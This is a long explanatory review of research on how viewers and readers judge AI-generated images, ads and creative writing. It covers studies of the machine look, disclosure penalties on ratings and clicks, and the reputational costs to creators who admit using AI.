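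Viewers may decide that a picture is AI-made because they don't like it, whereas the worked example assumes that they first see a machine look and then infer poor quality. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed a 2024 online test in which readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten judged whether people had made each of 50 pictures. The blog's author had removed AI pictures with obvious defects. Afterwards, 9,152 of the readers named a favourite from the pictures they had judged. They had called their own favourite human-made 76.6% of the time, while other readers called the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. The difference was 22.1 percentage points after allowing for each reader's general tendency to say "human".

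The effect was almost the same for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4 points), so it can't be due to readers recognising good human art. Liking a picture also wasn't a good reason to think a person had made it, since AI pictures made up 55.6% of favourites and 52.2% of the other pictures the same readers judged.

Readers named their favourite last, so they may have preferred pictures they already believed were made by humans. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems, judging who wrote each one only after rating it. A poem rated one point higher on a seven-point quality scale was 11.5 percentage points more likely to be judged human-written. This makes it more plausible that liking a work shapes beliefs about who made it, although people could have formed a view about who wrote a poem while still reading it.

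If dislike does lead people to label a work "AI", the label gives a buyer less information than it seems to. A viewer might find a picture dull, decide for that reason that a machine made it, and then mark it down for being machine-made, which counts the dullness twice.

A machine look can also come from too much polish. Chen and colleagues searched 49,268 written explanations of readers' verdicts for certain words. Readers who used words such as "generic" or "soulless" called the picture human 22% of the time, compared with 28% for phrases such as "too perfect" or "too clean" and 33% for mentions of errors such as odd hands. Some readers, 477 in all, said they mainly treated technically impressive art as AI, while 182 said they mainly treated it as human. Too much polish is a poor sign of carelessness, since a diligent illustrator might produce it on purpose. If viewers in the worked example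 flagged 40% of good human works for being too polished, and still flagged 20% of poor ones, the share of flagged works that were poor would fall from 71% to 62.5%.

### Spending and effort as evidence of quality

Buyers have long had some reason to trust sellers who spend heavily on appearances. Suppose an advertising campaign can bring either of two print shops 1,000 new customers, and each first sale earns $10. The good shop's customers come back and spend enough to earn it another $30 each, while the bad shop's customers never return. The campaign brings the good shop $40,000 and the bad one $10,000. If a handsome campaign costs $20,000, only the good shop will pay for it, so a customer who sees the campaign can infer that the shop expects people to come back, even if the pictures in it contain no information about the prints.

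Spence's more productive workers could acquire the signal more easily, whereas here both shops pay the same price and the good one gains more from it. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), a paper on written messages, lists three qualities that make a signal seem costly: it is hard to fake, people can check it, and the sender gives something up to send it. Generative AI may weaken all three. If a generator can produce an equally handsome campaign for $200, both shops will buy one, and customers will no longer be able to tell the shops apart by how their campaigns look. A campaign that looks machine-made is at least evidence that the shop did not spend the $20,000.

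People seem to infer low effort from AI use. In *The Taste of Effort*, Maurer and Buchbauer (2025) showed 220 people the same AI-generated advertisement for a plant-based burger from an invented restaurant. They told about half that the restaurant had made the picture with the image generator DALL-E 3, and the rest that its marketing department had made it. Those told about the AI rated the restaurant's effort on the ad 0.82 points lower on a seven-point scale. People who perceived less effort also expected the burger to taste worse, by 0.15 points for each point of effort. Each additional point of expected taste was associated with a 0.83-point higher intention to buy.

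Multiplying the three figures gives a fall of about 0.10 points in intention to buy through this chain. The effect is small, though its 95% confidence interval, from −0.21 to −0.02, excludes zero. Maurer and Buchbauer randomised only what people were told about the picture. The links from effort to taste and from taste to buying are correlations, which might arise because people with a good opinion of the restaurant gave high marks for everything. Participants were also told about the AI. A viewer who has to infer it from the picture is less certain, so a machine-made look probably has an even smaller effect through this route.

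In eight studies described in MediaCat's *AI disclosure*, Patil and Rice (2026) also found that people thought ads declared as AI-made were low-effort and assumed that the products were low-quality. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker when the ad stressed machine efficiency. This fits an inference about effort better than a general dislike of AI, because effort matters most for handmade goods. In a small interview study that MediaCat also describes, people aged 18 to 30 called fully AI-generated ads "cheap" and "lazy" but trusted ads more when they were made with AI assistance under human supervision.

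The inference about spending fails if good sellers use cheap pictures too. Once the better print shop realises that a $200 campaign brings in nearly as many customers, it has little reason to spend $20,000 and could put the savings into better paper. A machine-made look then stops distinguishing the two shops. The look is a bad sign only while good sellers avoid it, which they will do mainly if buyers already distrust it, so buyers' distrust can help to sustain itself.

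A buyer might argue that generating another image costs almost nothing, so a seller who publishes one in which a boat merges into the quay either didn't look or didn't care. This is a good argument about obvious errors, but not about a glossy finish or bright colours, which the seller may have chosen deliberately and which a second attempt might reproduce.

A finished AI picture may also not show whether it took a single prompt or two days of selection and retouching. In *Struggle Premium*, Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 70 university students about evidence of effort, such as videos of the process and records of the time spent. This evidence improved their views of both AI-generated and human work, while deliberate imperfections had little effect. The students still favoured human work, and 72.9% said they would pay more for it. The sample is small and the payments hypothetical,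 but the results suggest that people can revise a guess about effort when they get direct information.

### From the visible part to the hidden part

Suppose that half the sellers in a shop for 3D models are careful and half are careless. Careful sellers leave a visible flaw in the preview picture of 10% of their models, and 5% of their models deform badly when an animator bends an arm. For careless sellers, the figures are 60% and 40%. A buyer who sees a flawed preview is probably dealing with a careless seller, and the model has a 35% chance of deforming badly, compared with 16% if the preview is clean. The preview helps the buyer judge the joints, even though it doesn't show them, because the same person made both.

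If a separate company produces all the previews, the chance of a bad model is 22.5% whether or not the preview has the flaw. Many goods are closer to this second case. A restaurant's advertising picture and its burgers usually come from different people with different budgets, so a cheap picture is weak evidence about the food. The inference is more reasonable for a book and its illustrations, or a set of stock pictures from one seller, because one person may have done or skipped all the checking. Readers do sometimes judge a book's text by an AI-looking cover.

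Evidence from news is less clear. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image. If a cheap picture makes people doubt the reporting, the AI image should have reduced demand for the outlet's newsletter, but average demand changed little. However, participants had a poor memory of where the picture had come from. Many may never have considered its origin, and so would have had no reason to infer careless reporting from it.

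Buyers also have less need of the inference when they can judge the product itself. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people compared ads written by large language models with ads written by humans. Preference for the AI ad fell by 21.2% when people correctly identified it, but 50.3% of those who identified it still chose it. The paper counts this as a win for the AI ads, though it is effectively a tie. Weaker ads may also have been easier to identify, so knowing that a machine wrote them may not explain the whole 21.2% drop.

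### A test on real advertisements

The best market evidence on the machine look comes from Taboola, a company that places ads on news sites such as NBC News and USA Today. In July 2023 it gave its advertisers a free tool that made pictures with Stable Diffusion 2, an early image generator. Viewers were not told which pictures came from the tool. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) compares the results using Taboola's records from June to August 2023.

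Advertisers often run several versions of an ad to see which does best. The researchers kept sets in which one advertiser had launched both AI and human pictures on the same day, in the same campaign, for the same product and linking to the same page. They stopped counting for a set once any of its ads ended, so that successful ads did not gain from running longer. This left 4,633 ads from 202 advertisers, in 1,186 natural comparisons. The ads appeared on screen about 370 million times.

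Ads with AI pictures had a click-through rate of 0.76%, compared with 0.65% for ads with human pictures, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared ads within the same set. In a separate field test on Google's advertising network, fully AI-generated ads drew up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts, according to NYU Stern. However, disclosing that an ad was AI-generated cut clicks by about 31%, as The Decoder reported in *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*.

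Exner and colleagues then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate how AI-made each of the 1,751 pictures looked, from "definitely human-made" to "definitely AI-generated". Five people rated each picture, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. AI pictures averaged 0.489 and human pictures 0.385. The raters judged 41% of the AI pictures and 25% of the human ones likely or definitely AI, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.45. The raters could tell the two apart only slightly better than Runway's viewers could with video.

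| Who made the picture | Doesn't look AI-made | Looks AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.79% | 0.62% |
| A person | 0.67% | 0.55% |

The table shows click-through rates for each combination of origin (AI or human) and look (machine-made or human-made). Pictures that looked machine-made got fewer clicks than those that looked human-made, by 22% for AI pictures and 18% for human ones. AI pictures that passed as human had the highest rate. These averages mix very different products, though. The slides for *AI in disguise*, by Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues, show examples where click-through rates ranged from about 0.5% for one product to nearly 2% for another, a much larger gap than any in the table.

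A regression that compares ads within sets avoids this problem. Exner and colleagues estimated how the log odds of a click depended on a picture's origin, its look and the combination of the two, allowing for the ad's cost, wording and measured visual features. If s is how AI-made a picture looks, from 0 to 1, the advantage of an AI picture over a human picture with the same score is:

0.2872 − 0.5175s

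The advantage is zero when s = 0.2872/0.5175, or about 0.55, just past the "not sure" midpoint of the scale. Because clicks are rare, the formula's change in the odds is almost the same as the change in the click-through rate.

| Look score (s) | Clicks on an AI picture compared with a human picture of the same score |
|---|---|
| 0 (definitely human-made) | 33% more |
| 0.25 | 17% more |
| 0.50 | 3% more |
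| 0.55 | No difference |
| 0.75 | 10% fewer |
| 1 (definitely AI-generated) | 21% fewer |

An advertiser choosing between an AI picture and a typical human one needs a slightly different comparison, because the human picture will usually look less AI-made. Compared with a human picture that has the average score of 0.385, an AI picture loses its advantage when its own score reaches about 0.51. Both thresholds are approximate, since the standard errors of the two coefficients are about a third the size of the coefficients themselves. The average AI picture scored 0.489, very close to both thresholds, which helps explain why AI and human ads did about equally well overall.

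In the regression, going from 0 to 1 on the look scale halved the clicks on AI pictures but reduced clicks on human pictures by only an estimated 16%, a fall that could have been due to chance. This is a problem for a simple version of the quality inference, in which a machine look by itself makes people think less of the advertiser, because the look should then have hurt human pictures as much as AI ones.

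Exner and colleagues interpret this as a harsher reaction to artificial-looking content when it really is AI-made. But viewers did not know which pictures were AI-made, so the AI pictures that looked artificial must have differed from human pictures with similar scores in some way that the ratings and measured features missed. Malformed hands and nonsensical objects are obvious candidates. If these flaws were the difference, part of the lost traffic came from people reacting to ugly or confusing pictures, without inferring anything about hidden quality.

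People who suspect that a product is shoddy should be less likely to buy it, so purchases after the click might have helped show whether an AI-made look raises that suspicion. Among ads aimed at making sales, Exner and colleagues found no reliable difference in the share of clicks that led to a purchase, either between AI and human pictures or between AI pictures that looked more and less AI-made. But the most suspicious people had probably not clicked, and those who did could judge the product from the seller's page.

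### Features that look AI-made and features AI images have

Exner and colleagues also examined which visual features made raters think a picture was AI-made, and which were more common in Taboola's AI pictures. Each result below controls for the other measured features.

| Feature | Effect on how AI-made it looks | In AI pictures compared with human ones |
|---|---|---|
| Strong colour | More | More common |
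| Warm tones | More | More common |
| Visible text | More | Less common |
| High aesthetic score | Less | More common |
| Large face | Less | Probably more common |
| Small or medium face | Less | Less common |
| High contrast | No clear effect | More common |
| Sharpness | No clear effect | Less common |
| Brightness | No clear effect | Less common |

The raters were right about colour and warmth but wrong about text, perhaps because they remembered garbled lettering in other AI pictures. Most of the AI pictures here contained no text. The raters made little use of contrast, sharpness and brightness, which were among the strongest real differences. Across all the features, the correlation between what made a picture look AI-made and what AI pictures actually had was −0.19, which is not distinguishable from zero. The raters therefore judged whether an ad looked machine-made by a loose set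 of cues, some of them accurate, and an advertiser could make an ad look more or less human-made by changing the size of a face.

The 30 December 2025 version of Exner, Hartmann and colleagues' *AI in Disguise* changes one of these findings. According to Netzer's February 2026 summary, *AI in Disguise*, high aesthetic quality makes a picture look more AI-made, the reverse of the January 2025 result. BestMediaInfo's *AI-generated ads deliver human-level CTR in live campaigns* likewise lists over-polished visuals and strong symmetry among the signs of AI. The four click-through rates are unchanged, according to MediaCat's *Disguised AI ads outperform human ones*, and large faces and intense colour still have the same effects.

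The later slides list six more visual features, including aspect ratio and visual complexity. Adding these may have reversed the result for aesthetics, because each estimate depends on which other features the analysis holds constant. Until somebody explains the change, the study is poor evidence on whether attractive pictures look human or AI-made. Readers of Astral Codex Ten were similarly divided, tending to credit their favourites to people but also taking "too perfect" as a sign of AI.

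### How far the advertising results reach

The machine look was not randomly assigned, because advertisers chose which of the tool's pictures to run, and a picture that looks AI-made may also be confusing or badly composed. A proper test would take one picture, change only how AI-made it looks, and show the versions to randomly chosen people. The ratings also came from paid workers who were asked directly whether each picture was AI-made. People reading the news in 2023 may not have considered this, although they could still have disliked something about a picture that the raters later called artificial.

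All the data come from one platform and one generator in the summer of 2023, when fewer people had learned to look for AI. To check whether newer models would remove the machine look, Exner and colleagues recreated 48 of the AI pictures with Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, both from 2024. The new pictures looked less AI-made on average, but their scores still ranged from 0.28 to about 0.75, on both sides of the point where AI's advantage disappeared. According to MediaCat, the later version adds models from 2025, and people still recognised some of their pictures as AI. If current generators put most pictures well below 0.55, and people still respond to the look as they did in 2023, AI ads should now attract more clicks on average than human-made ones.

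## Why the same work is rated lower once it is declared AI-made

People who saw Taboola's ads in 2023 weren't told which pictures were AI-generated, so their clicks can't measure the effect of declaring AI authorship alone. Measuring that requires two groups who see the same work but believe different things about who made it.

### One work, two stated authors

Researchers take a single poem or picture, tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that a person made it and the rest that an AI did, and ask everyone to rate it. The disclosure penalty is the first group's average rating minus the second's. Random assignment should make the two groups otherwise alike, and both rate the same work, so the gap can't be explained by a difference in skill between people and machines. *Know Your Author* (2026), a study of short fiction, uses this design because much of the earlier evidence came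 from comparing different human and AI works, which mixes the effect of the label with any difference between the works.

The method usually requires telling some participants something false. It works best when each person sees only one label, because somebody who rates five "human" pictures and five "AI" ones can guess what the researchers are testing. Chen and colleagues also point out that it cannot show how people come to believe a work is AI-made when nobody has said so.

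### Sixteen experiments on creative writing

Most of the evidence on how people rate the same piece of writing under different author labels comes from one team. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), Raj, Berg and Seamans report 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024. Each participant read one poem or story, usually by ChatGPT. The researchers told some participants that an AI model had written it and others that a person had. In most of the experiments, they described that person as "a participant in a prior study".

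The AI label lowered evaluations by 6.2% on average, according to the trade-magazine article *The authenticity penalty*, and the fall was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments. The pooled effect was small, with a Cohen's d of 0.24, meaning that the two averages were 0.24 standard deviations apart. If ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a random reader told "human" would give a higher rating than a random reader told "AI" about 57% of the time. A lower rating does not always mean a lower payment, since Abel and Johnson found that an AI label lowered a short story's ratings without reducing what people would pay to finish it.

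The team's first results suggested a narrower penalty. In *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), 1,383 people read factual or fictional accounts of the moon landing, Amelia Earhart's disappearance or the Mona Lisa, and the AI label made no measurable difference. Readers enjoyed the factual accounts more than the fictional ones by 0.56 standard deviations, more than twice the size of the AI penalty in the later pooled results. Another 1,342 people read poems about impermanence, regret or memory. For these, the label lowered ratings of creativity, quality and enjoyment by between 0.14 and 0.18 standard deviations, and most of the drop came from poems written in the first person. Raj and colleagues suggested that people object when a machine seems to speak from human experience.

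Further tests did not support that idea. First-person prose did not fare reliably worse than third-person prose. In one experiment, stories about aliens drew a smaller penalty than stories about people, as the idea predicts. In the next, which used rewritten stories, that difference disappeared, and stories about animals drew a larger penalty on creativity and quality. The experiment with factual accounts is not among the 16 because the team later limited itself to creative writing, but including it barely changes the pooled result.

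The team then tried to get rid of the penalty in other ways:

- They asked some readers to judge a story's artistry and others its objective quality and coherence. The penalty was about the same for both groups.
- They gave readers an article about the emotional or intellectual abilities of AI. The articles changed what readers thought AI could do, but not how they rated the stories.
- They gave the AI a name, a gender and a picture. This made the penalty worse in one experiment and had no clear effect in two repeats.
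- They described the work as a collaboration between a person and an AI. Readers marked it down about as much as work declared wholly AI-made.

The last result held even for prizewinning human fiction. In the final experiment, 1,572 people read one of five stories that had won a writing competition between 2018 and 2022. Compared with readers who thought a person had written the story alone, those who thought an AI had written it rated its appeal 0.393 points lower, and those who thought a person had written it with an AI model rated it 0.390 points lower. ChatGPT almost certainly didn't write these stories, so weak AI prose can't explain the lower ratings. The result suggests that authors who use AI a little and admit it may also be rated lower, although the label didn't say how much the AI had helped, and readers may have assumed it helped a lot.

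All the participants came from one online recruitment platform. Dolan (2026) notes in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that the platform's users tend to be fairly tech-savvy and that reactions to pictures or music could differ.

### What authenticity explains

In eight of the experiments the team also asked how authentic the writing seemed. They used a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a label into a part that runs through some intermediate belief and a part that does not. It has two steps. The first estimates how much the AI label changes perceived authenticity (a). The second estimates how evaluations depend on authenticity (b) and on the label (c′) when both are in the same equation. Then:

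total effect = a × b + c′

*The authenticity penalty* reports that an AI label lowered evaluations by 0.327 points in total. About nine-tenths of that drop, 0.292 points, came through lower authenticity. The remaining 0.034 points could easily be due to chance. Each extra point of authenticity went with 0.611 points of evaluation, which implies that the label lowered authenticity by a little under half a point.

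The random labels show that declaring AI authorship makes people think a text less authentic and rate it lower. As with Maurer and Buchbauer's chain from effort to taste, they don't show that seeming less authentic causes the lower rating, because the researchers randomised only the label. Readers may call a story authentic because they enjoyed it, and readers annoyed by the label may give low marks for everything, including authenticity.

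In an experiment with 2,753 readers, perceived humanness, emotional response, meaningfulness, authenticity and effort could each account for the whole penalty for declared AI authorship when researchers considered it alone. They can't all be the sole cause, so they may be different measures of the same general good or bad impression.

In another experiment, the AI label appeared to *raise* ratings once the researchers controlled for perceived effort. But readers who are told that an AI wrote a story and still credit it with great effort are probably either AI enthusiasts or people who loved the story, so comparing them with ordinary readers undoes the benefit of random assignment. The result therefore doesn't show that readers prefer AI writing when they think the AI tried hard.

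Authenticity is the best-supported explanation for the penalty. It accounted for the penalty in every experiment that measured it, and it was still related to ratings when the analysis included the other explanations. The same method doesn't support every explanation, since a feeling that AI threatened human identity failed to account for the penalty in both experiments that tested it. But "authentic" is close in meaning to "made by a person", so readers who rate a story's authenticity may partly be repeating the label. A stronger test would change authenticity directly, for instance by telling some readers that the AI had based its story on a real diary, and then check whether the penalty shrank.

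### Pictures and advertisements

The penalty also appears in visual art. Chen and colleagues review studies in which people found the same paintings less beautiful, less profound and less valuable when they were labelled as AI-made. They also review similar results for abstract paintings at an art fair. Horton, White and Iyengar, in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (2023), found that people marked down pictures labelled as AI-made even when they said they could not tell them from human-made ones.

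They also found that people thought a human-labelled picture more creative when they compared it with one labelled as AI. A gallery that hangs a declared AI picture beside a painting might therefore raise the painting's standing. In studies where each participant sees both labels, the comparison may also raise the human picture's rating and so widen the gap. Raj, Berg and Seamans avoided this by showing each reader a single text.

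Researchers at New York University and Emory University found that clicks on advertisements fell by up to 31.5% after AI involvement was disclosed, according to the abstract of their paper in Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025). Dataïads, which sells advertising software, reports in its article *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025* that the field test ran beauty advertisements on Google's display network and recorded 4,026 clicks from 105,999 showings.

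| Advertisement | Click-through rate |
|---|---|
| Made by human experts, no label | 3.73% |
| Made by AI, no label | 4.44% |
| Declared to involve AI | 2.56% |

The 31.5% fall is the gap between the first and last rows. The Decoder reports that the comparison is with unlabelled human ads, so the figure combines the effect of the label with differences between the ads. If AI had made every labelled ad from scratch, and those ads would have reached 4.44% without the label, the label itself would have reduced clicks by 42%. But the researchers also tested human ads that AI had modified, which did about as well as the human originals. Labelling those would have reduced clicks by closer to 31%. The penalty for declaring the same ad AI-made is probably between these two figures.

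A loss of a third of clicks and a 6.2% fall in ratings may reflect similar changes in opinion. Few people click on any ad, so a modest loss of interest removes a large share of those who do. Suppose that people's interest in an ad follows a bell curve and that only those above a high threshold click. A fall in the click-through rate from 4.44% to 2.56% then requires average interest to drop by only 0.25 standard deviations, and a fall from 3.73% requires a drop of 0.17. The effect on ratings of creative writing was 0.24.

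Patil and Rice's eight studies, some of which used data from Meta, found that click-through rates fell by 2.23 percentage points after disclosure, according to MediaCat. That is a larger drop in points than on Google's network, but the proportion of clicks lost can't be calculated without the starting rate. Taboola's ads had click-through rates below 1%, so they could not have lost 2.23 points.

### Why people mark the work down

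There are at least four plausible reasons for the penalty, and each leads to different predictions.

| Reason for the lower rating | When the penalty should be largest | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort suggests low quality | When quality is hard to judge directly | Evidence of hard work |
| The work is no longer a trace of a person | For art and personal expression | A person's visible part in making it |
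| Only humans can be creative | Among people who believe this | A change in that belief |
| Using AI is wrong | Among people who object to how companies build or use it | Consent and payment for artists |

Readers may infer low quality from low effort, as people seemed to do with the burger advertisement. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2025) studied engagement on TikTok after the platform introduced AI labels and ran six experiments. Viewers thought creators who used AI had tried less hard, and they felt less personal connection to them. Signs of greater effort reduced the loss. This fits the larger penalty for handmade products in Patil and Rice's studies and the benefit that Sultana and colleagues found from evidence of the process, though human work kept a strong lead in their survey. The collaboration results are harder to explain this way, because a person who writes with an AI presumably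 does some of the work and should escape some of the penalty, unless readers assume that anyone who uses AI has done almost nothing.

Effort would matter even to a buyer who cared only about quality. Other buyers may value a work for its connection to the person who made it. In *Art and Authenticity* (2012), Newman and Bloom asked why an original painting is worth more than a duplicate that looks identical. In five experiments, people considered imagined cases of someone copying an object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture. Their answers suggested that an original is valued both as the result of a unique creative performance and for its physical contact with the artist.

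An AI picture poses a similar problem, because a buyer may admit that the harbour looks perfect and still be bothered that nobody chose to paint it. Physical contact with the artist matters less here, since no painter touches a digital file even when a person makes it, but the performance matters just as much. If this is why people mark AI work down, the penalty should be smaller where nobody expects personal expression, as in a diagram of a fuse box. The experiment in which some readers judged a story's artistry and others its coherence found no such difference, but this is weak evidence against the explanation, because those judging coherence were still reading a story and may still have expected personal expression.

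Other people may think that a machine cannot be creative, whatever it produces. Millet, Buehler and colleagues, in *Defending humankind* (2023), found that an AI label made the same artwork seem less creative and less awe-inspiring, especially to people who believed that only humans can be creative. But that belief wasn't randomly assigned, and people who hold it may differ from others in many ways. The articles about AI's abilities changed readers' views of AI without reducing the penalty, which also counts somewhat against this explanation. It doesn't rule the explanation out, because readers may accept that a model is impressive without accepting that it is creative.

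Moral objections are the least tested of the four. Some people think that AI companies took artists' work without permission, or that generators will put illustrators out of work. They might mark down an AI picture in protest, even if they find it beautiful and know that somebody worked on it for days. Such objections would explain why a little AI help lowers ratings as much as a lot, since people would be objecting to any use of the tool. If they do, the penalty should be smaller for a model trained only on pictures whose makers had agreed and been paid. None of the 16 experiments on writing varied how the AI was trained. Disapproval can also extend to the person. Across 13 experiments, *The transparency dilemma* found lower trust in people who disclose AI use, apparently because others see their conduct as less legitimate.

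To separate these explanations, a researcher could have a painter copy the flawless AI harbour onto canvas by hand, over 60 hours, and tell buyers how it was made. Buyers who care about effort should have almost no objection left. Those who want a trace of a person would find it in her brushwork, but not in the idea for the scene. People who think that only humans create would probably still object to the composition, and moral objectors would ask where the model's training pictures came from. One buyer may act on several of these explanations at once.

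### A penalty for AI or a bonus for people

All 16 writing experiments compared an AI label with a human one, so the 6.2% gap could come from readers marking down AI work, marking up human work, or both. Suppose readers rate a story 5.5 when it is labeled as human-written and 5.0 when it is labeled as AI-written. If the same story scores 5.5 with no label, the AI label lowers the rating by half a point, and someone selling AI writing gains by leaving it off. If the unlabeled story scores 5.0, the human label raises the rating by half a point, so human writers gain by labeling their work and sellers of AI writing gain nothing by leaving the label off.

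The best-known evidence of a bonus for human work is an experiment that MIT Sloan describes as finding "human favoritism". Ten professionals from a leading consulting firm wrote copy for five products, such as an air fryer, and five good causes, such as recycling. ChatGPT-4 wrote copy for the same ten. Each side also produced versions with access to the other's work. About 1,200 people then rated the results. One group knew nothing about how the copy was written, a second knew the four possible methods, and a third knew which method produced each text.

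People who didn't know who had written the copy preferred the versions on which AI had made the final decisions. When people knew that a professional had written a text alone, they rated it higher than the uninformed group did and said they would pay roughly 20% more for it. Knowing that AI had written a text, or helped write it, made no significant difference. The researchers concluded that people favour humans but are not averse to AI.

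This seriously challenges the idea that people simply dislike AI work, but the experiment could have missed a small penalty. Each combination of text type and information had only about 100 raters. If each rater had given one score, a study of that size would detect a true penalty of 0.24 standard deviations only about 40% of the time. Each person rated ten texts, which makes the averages more precise, though not necessarily enough to reveal a small penalty. The experiment also avoided deception, so human copy was never labeled as AI, or AI copy as human. The bonus and the missing penalty therefore come from different texts.

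The bonus might also reflect respect for experts rather than for humans. The researchers argue against this because the second group knew that top professionals were among the possible authors and did not rate the human copy higher. But as far as that group knew, any given text could equally have come from ChatGPT, so the professionals' reputation could do little to raise its rating. Raj, Berg and Seamans usually described their human author as a previous study participant, which carries no prestige, and still found a gap. Their readers were also judging stories and poems. The people who rated the copy imagined they were sellers looking for an effective advertisement, and may have cared less about who wrote it.

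A group that receives no label helps to settle the matter, but only if researchers know what the people in it assume. Let H be the average rating with a human label, A the average with an AI label and U the average with none. If people without a label react to their own guess, and a share p of them guess that a person made the work, then:

U = pH + (1 − p)A

Let H, U and A be the average ratings for work labelled human, unlabelled and labelled AI, and let p be the share of people who assume the unlabelled work is human. The apparent bonus for a human label, H − U, equals (1 − p)(H − A), and the apparent deduction for an AI label, U − A, equals p(H − A). If H − A is half a point and 80% of people guess "human", the experiment will show a deduction of 0.4 and a bonus of 0.1. If only 20% guess "human", it will show a deduction of 0.1 and a bonus of 0.4. The same attitudes can therefore look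 like aversion to AI when people expect human work, and like favouritism towards humans when they expect AI. In an experiment with more than 1,300 people, Jiaqi Zhu and a colleague at the University of Michigan gave some participants AI-written messages, such as an emailed apology, with no information about the author, and told others that the author could be either a person or an AI.

Chen and colleagues' review mentions more direct evidence that people rate pictures lower for being AI-made. People rated an image without knowing who made it, then rated it lower after learning that it was AI-made. Their first rating serves as the comparison without a label.

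A large field experiment found signs of both effects, though not with creative work. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues randomly varied the summaries of customer reviews that 152,634 users saw on an Asian car-sales site. The summaries listed either both strengths and weaknesses or only strengths, and each had an AI label, a "Human Editor-Generated" label or no label. The percentages below are shares of the cars that users viewed.

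| Summary and label | Led to a dealer appointment | Led to a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths and weaknesses, no label | 2.51% | 0.10% |
| Strengths and weaknesses, human label | 2.41% | 0.14% |
| Strengths and weaknesses, AI label | 2.97% | 0.05% |
| Strengths only, no label | 2.70% | 0.12% |
| Strengths only, human label | 2.70% | 0.16% |
| Strengths only, AI label | 2.47% | 0.12% |

For summaries that included weaknesses, the AI label cut purchases from 70 to 38, while the human label raised them to 97. For summaries of strengths alone, the AI label made almost no difference (87 against 85), and the human label raised purchases to 110. The results for strengths-only summaries look like favouritism towards human work, although both increases under the human label are small enough to be due to chance.

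The AI label also increased dealer appointments when the summary included weaknesses, which a general dislike of AI would not explain. Choi and colleagues suggest that buyers trusted the AI to have read all the reviews, so they found the strengths worth a visit to the dealer but were alarmed by the weaknesses because they were about to spend around $62,000.

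## How the penalty spreads from the work to its maker

A reputational penalty is a lower judgment of the person, brand or outlet behind a work. Unlike a low rating for one story, it carries over to whatever else they make, and it can arise even when the work itself is not rated lower. McGuire, in *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation*, reports three experiments and a field survey that compared creative work by a person and an AI with work by two people. Ratings of the work did not reliably differ, but people judged creators more harshly if their partner was an AI, and thought they had put in less effort. Readers in the 16 writing experiments did give lower ratings to stories by a person and an AI, but those experiments compared them with stories by a lone human author.

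How much a maker loses depends partly on whether the maker discloses the AI use, somebody else exposes it, or people suspect it without proof.

### Makers who disclose AI use

In a study for the journal *Academy of Management Discoveries*, Joel Carnevale, Anand Benegal and Lynne Vincent tested whether fame protects or hurts artists who admit to using AI. Fame might protect them because people tend to give those they admire the benefit of the doubt. Or famous artists might suffer more than beginners because admirers expect originality from them. *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they’ve collaborated with AI* (Carnevale, 2026) describes two experiments.

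In the first, everyone heard the same short piece of music, supposedly from a forthcoming video game's soundtrack. The researchers told some participants that the Oscar-winning film composer Hans Zimmer had written it, and others that a first-year music student had. Carnevale says in a podcast interview, posted by Nickels as *Should Artists Admit They Use AI?*, that Benegal actually composed it. Within each group, some participants were told that the composer had worked "in collaboration with AI technology", while the rest heard nothing about AI.

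Disclosure lowered both composers' reputations and made both seem less competent. Zimmer's name helped him only in that participants gave him more of the credit for the music and assumed that the student had relied more on the AI, although nobody had told them how much it had done. This did not make up for the damage. The choice of Zimmer may have affected the result. FIU News' *AI may boost productivity* (2026) reports that he has said he would not use AI to compose, so participants who knew this could have thought him a hypocrite. They would not have had that reason to think less of a star known for experimenting with machines.

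The second experiment concerned an advertising employee with industry awards and a reputation for good ideas. In different versions, the employee said they used AI for creative work, said they used it only for administrative tasks such as scheduling, said they avoided it because creativity should come from a person's own thoughts and experiences, or didn't mention AI. Admitting to creative use harmed the employee's reputation, and admitting to administrative use harmed it somewhat less. The employee's reputation was no better when they said they avoided AI than when they didn't mention it.

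That last result probably depends on what people assume when they are told nothing about AI use. If they already assume that an admired colleague does their own thinking, they learn nothing new from a denial. The employee's reputation was also so good at the start that a denial could do little to improve it. A denial might help more if it came from an unknown freelancer, or from someone in a trade where everyone expects AI.

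Participants in neither experiment judged a second piece of work by the same person, so we can only infer from their opinions of the maker that the penalty spreads to later work. The closest evidence is that participants were less keen to collaborate with a colleague who relied on AI.

The experiments also did not vary how much the AI contributed. *Better Late Than Early* describes 12 experiments with 5,272 people that varied when creators used the AI. Creators seemed less creative when they took the AI's recommendations at the start of their work rather than at the end. An illustrator who paints over an AI sketch might therefore lose more standing than one who asks an AI to suggest final touches, even if both work the same number of hours.

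### Trust in people and brands

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found a similar penalty in a much wider range of work. Their 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma* covered professors, job applicants, analysts, designers and investment funds. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants, according to the researchers' own article, University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025). Dibia puts the number at more than 3,000, but the researchers' figure is probably the better one.

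*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when people were told that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had checked its output. It also made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. People who liked technology and thought AI was accurate reacted less strongly, but frequent users of AI still penalised others for using it.

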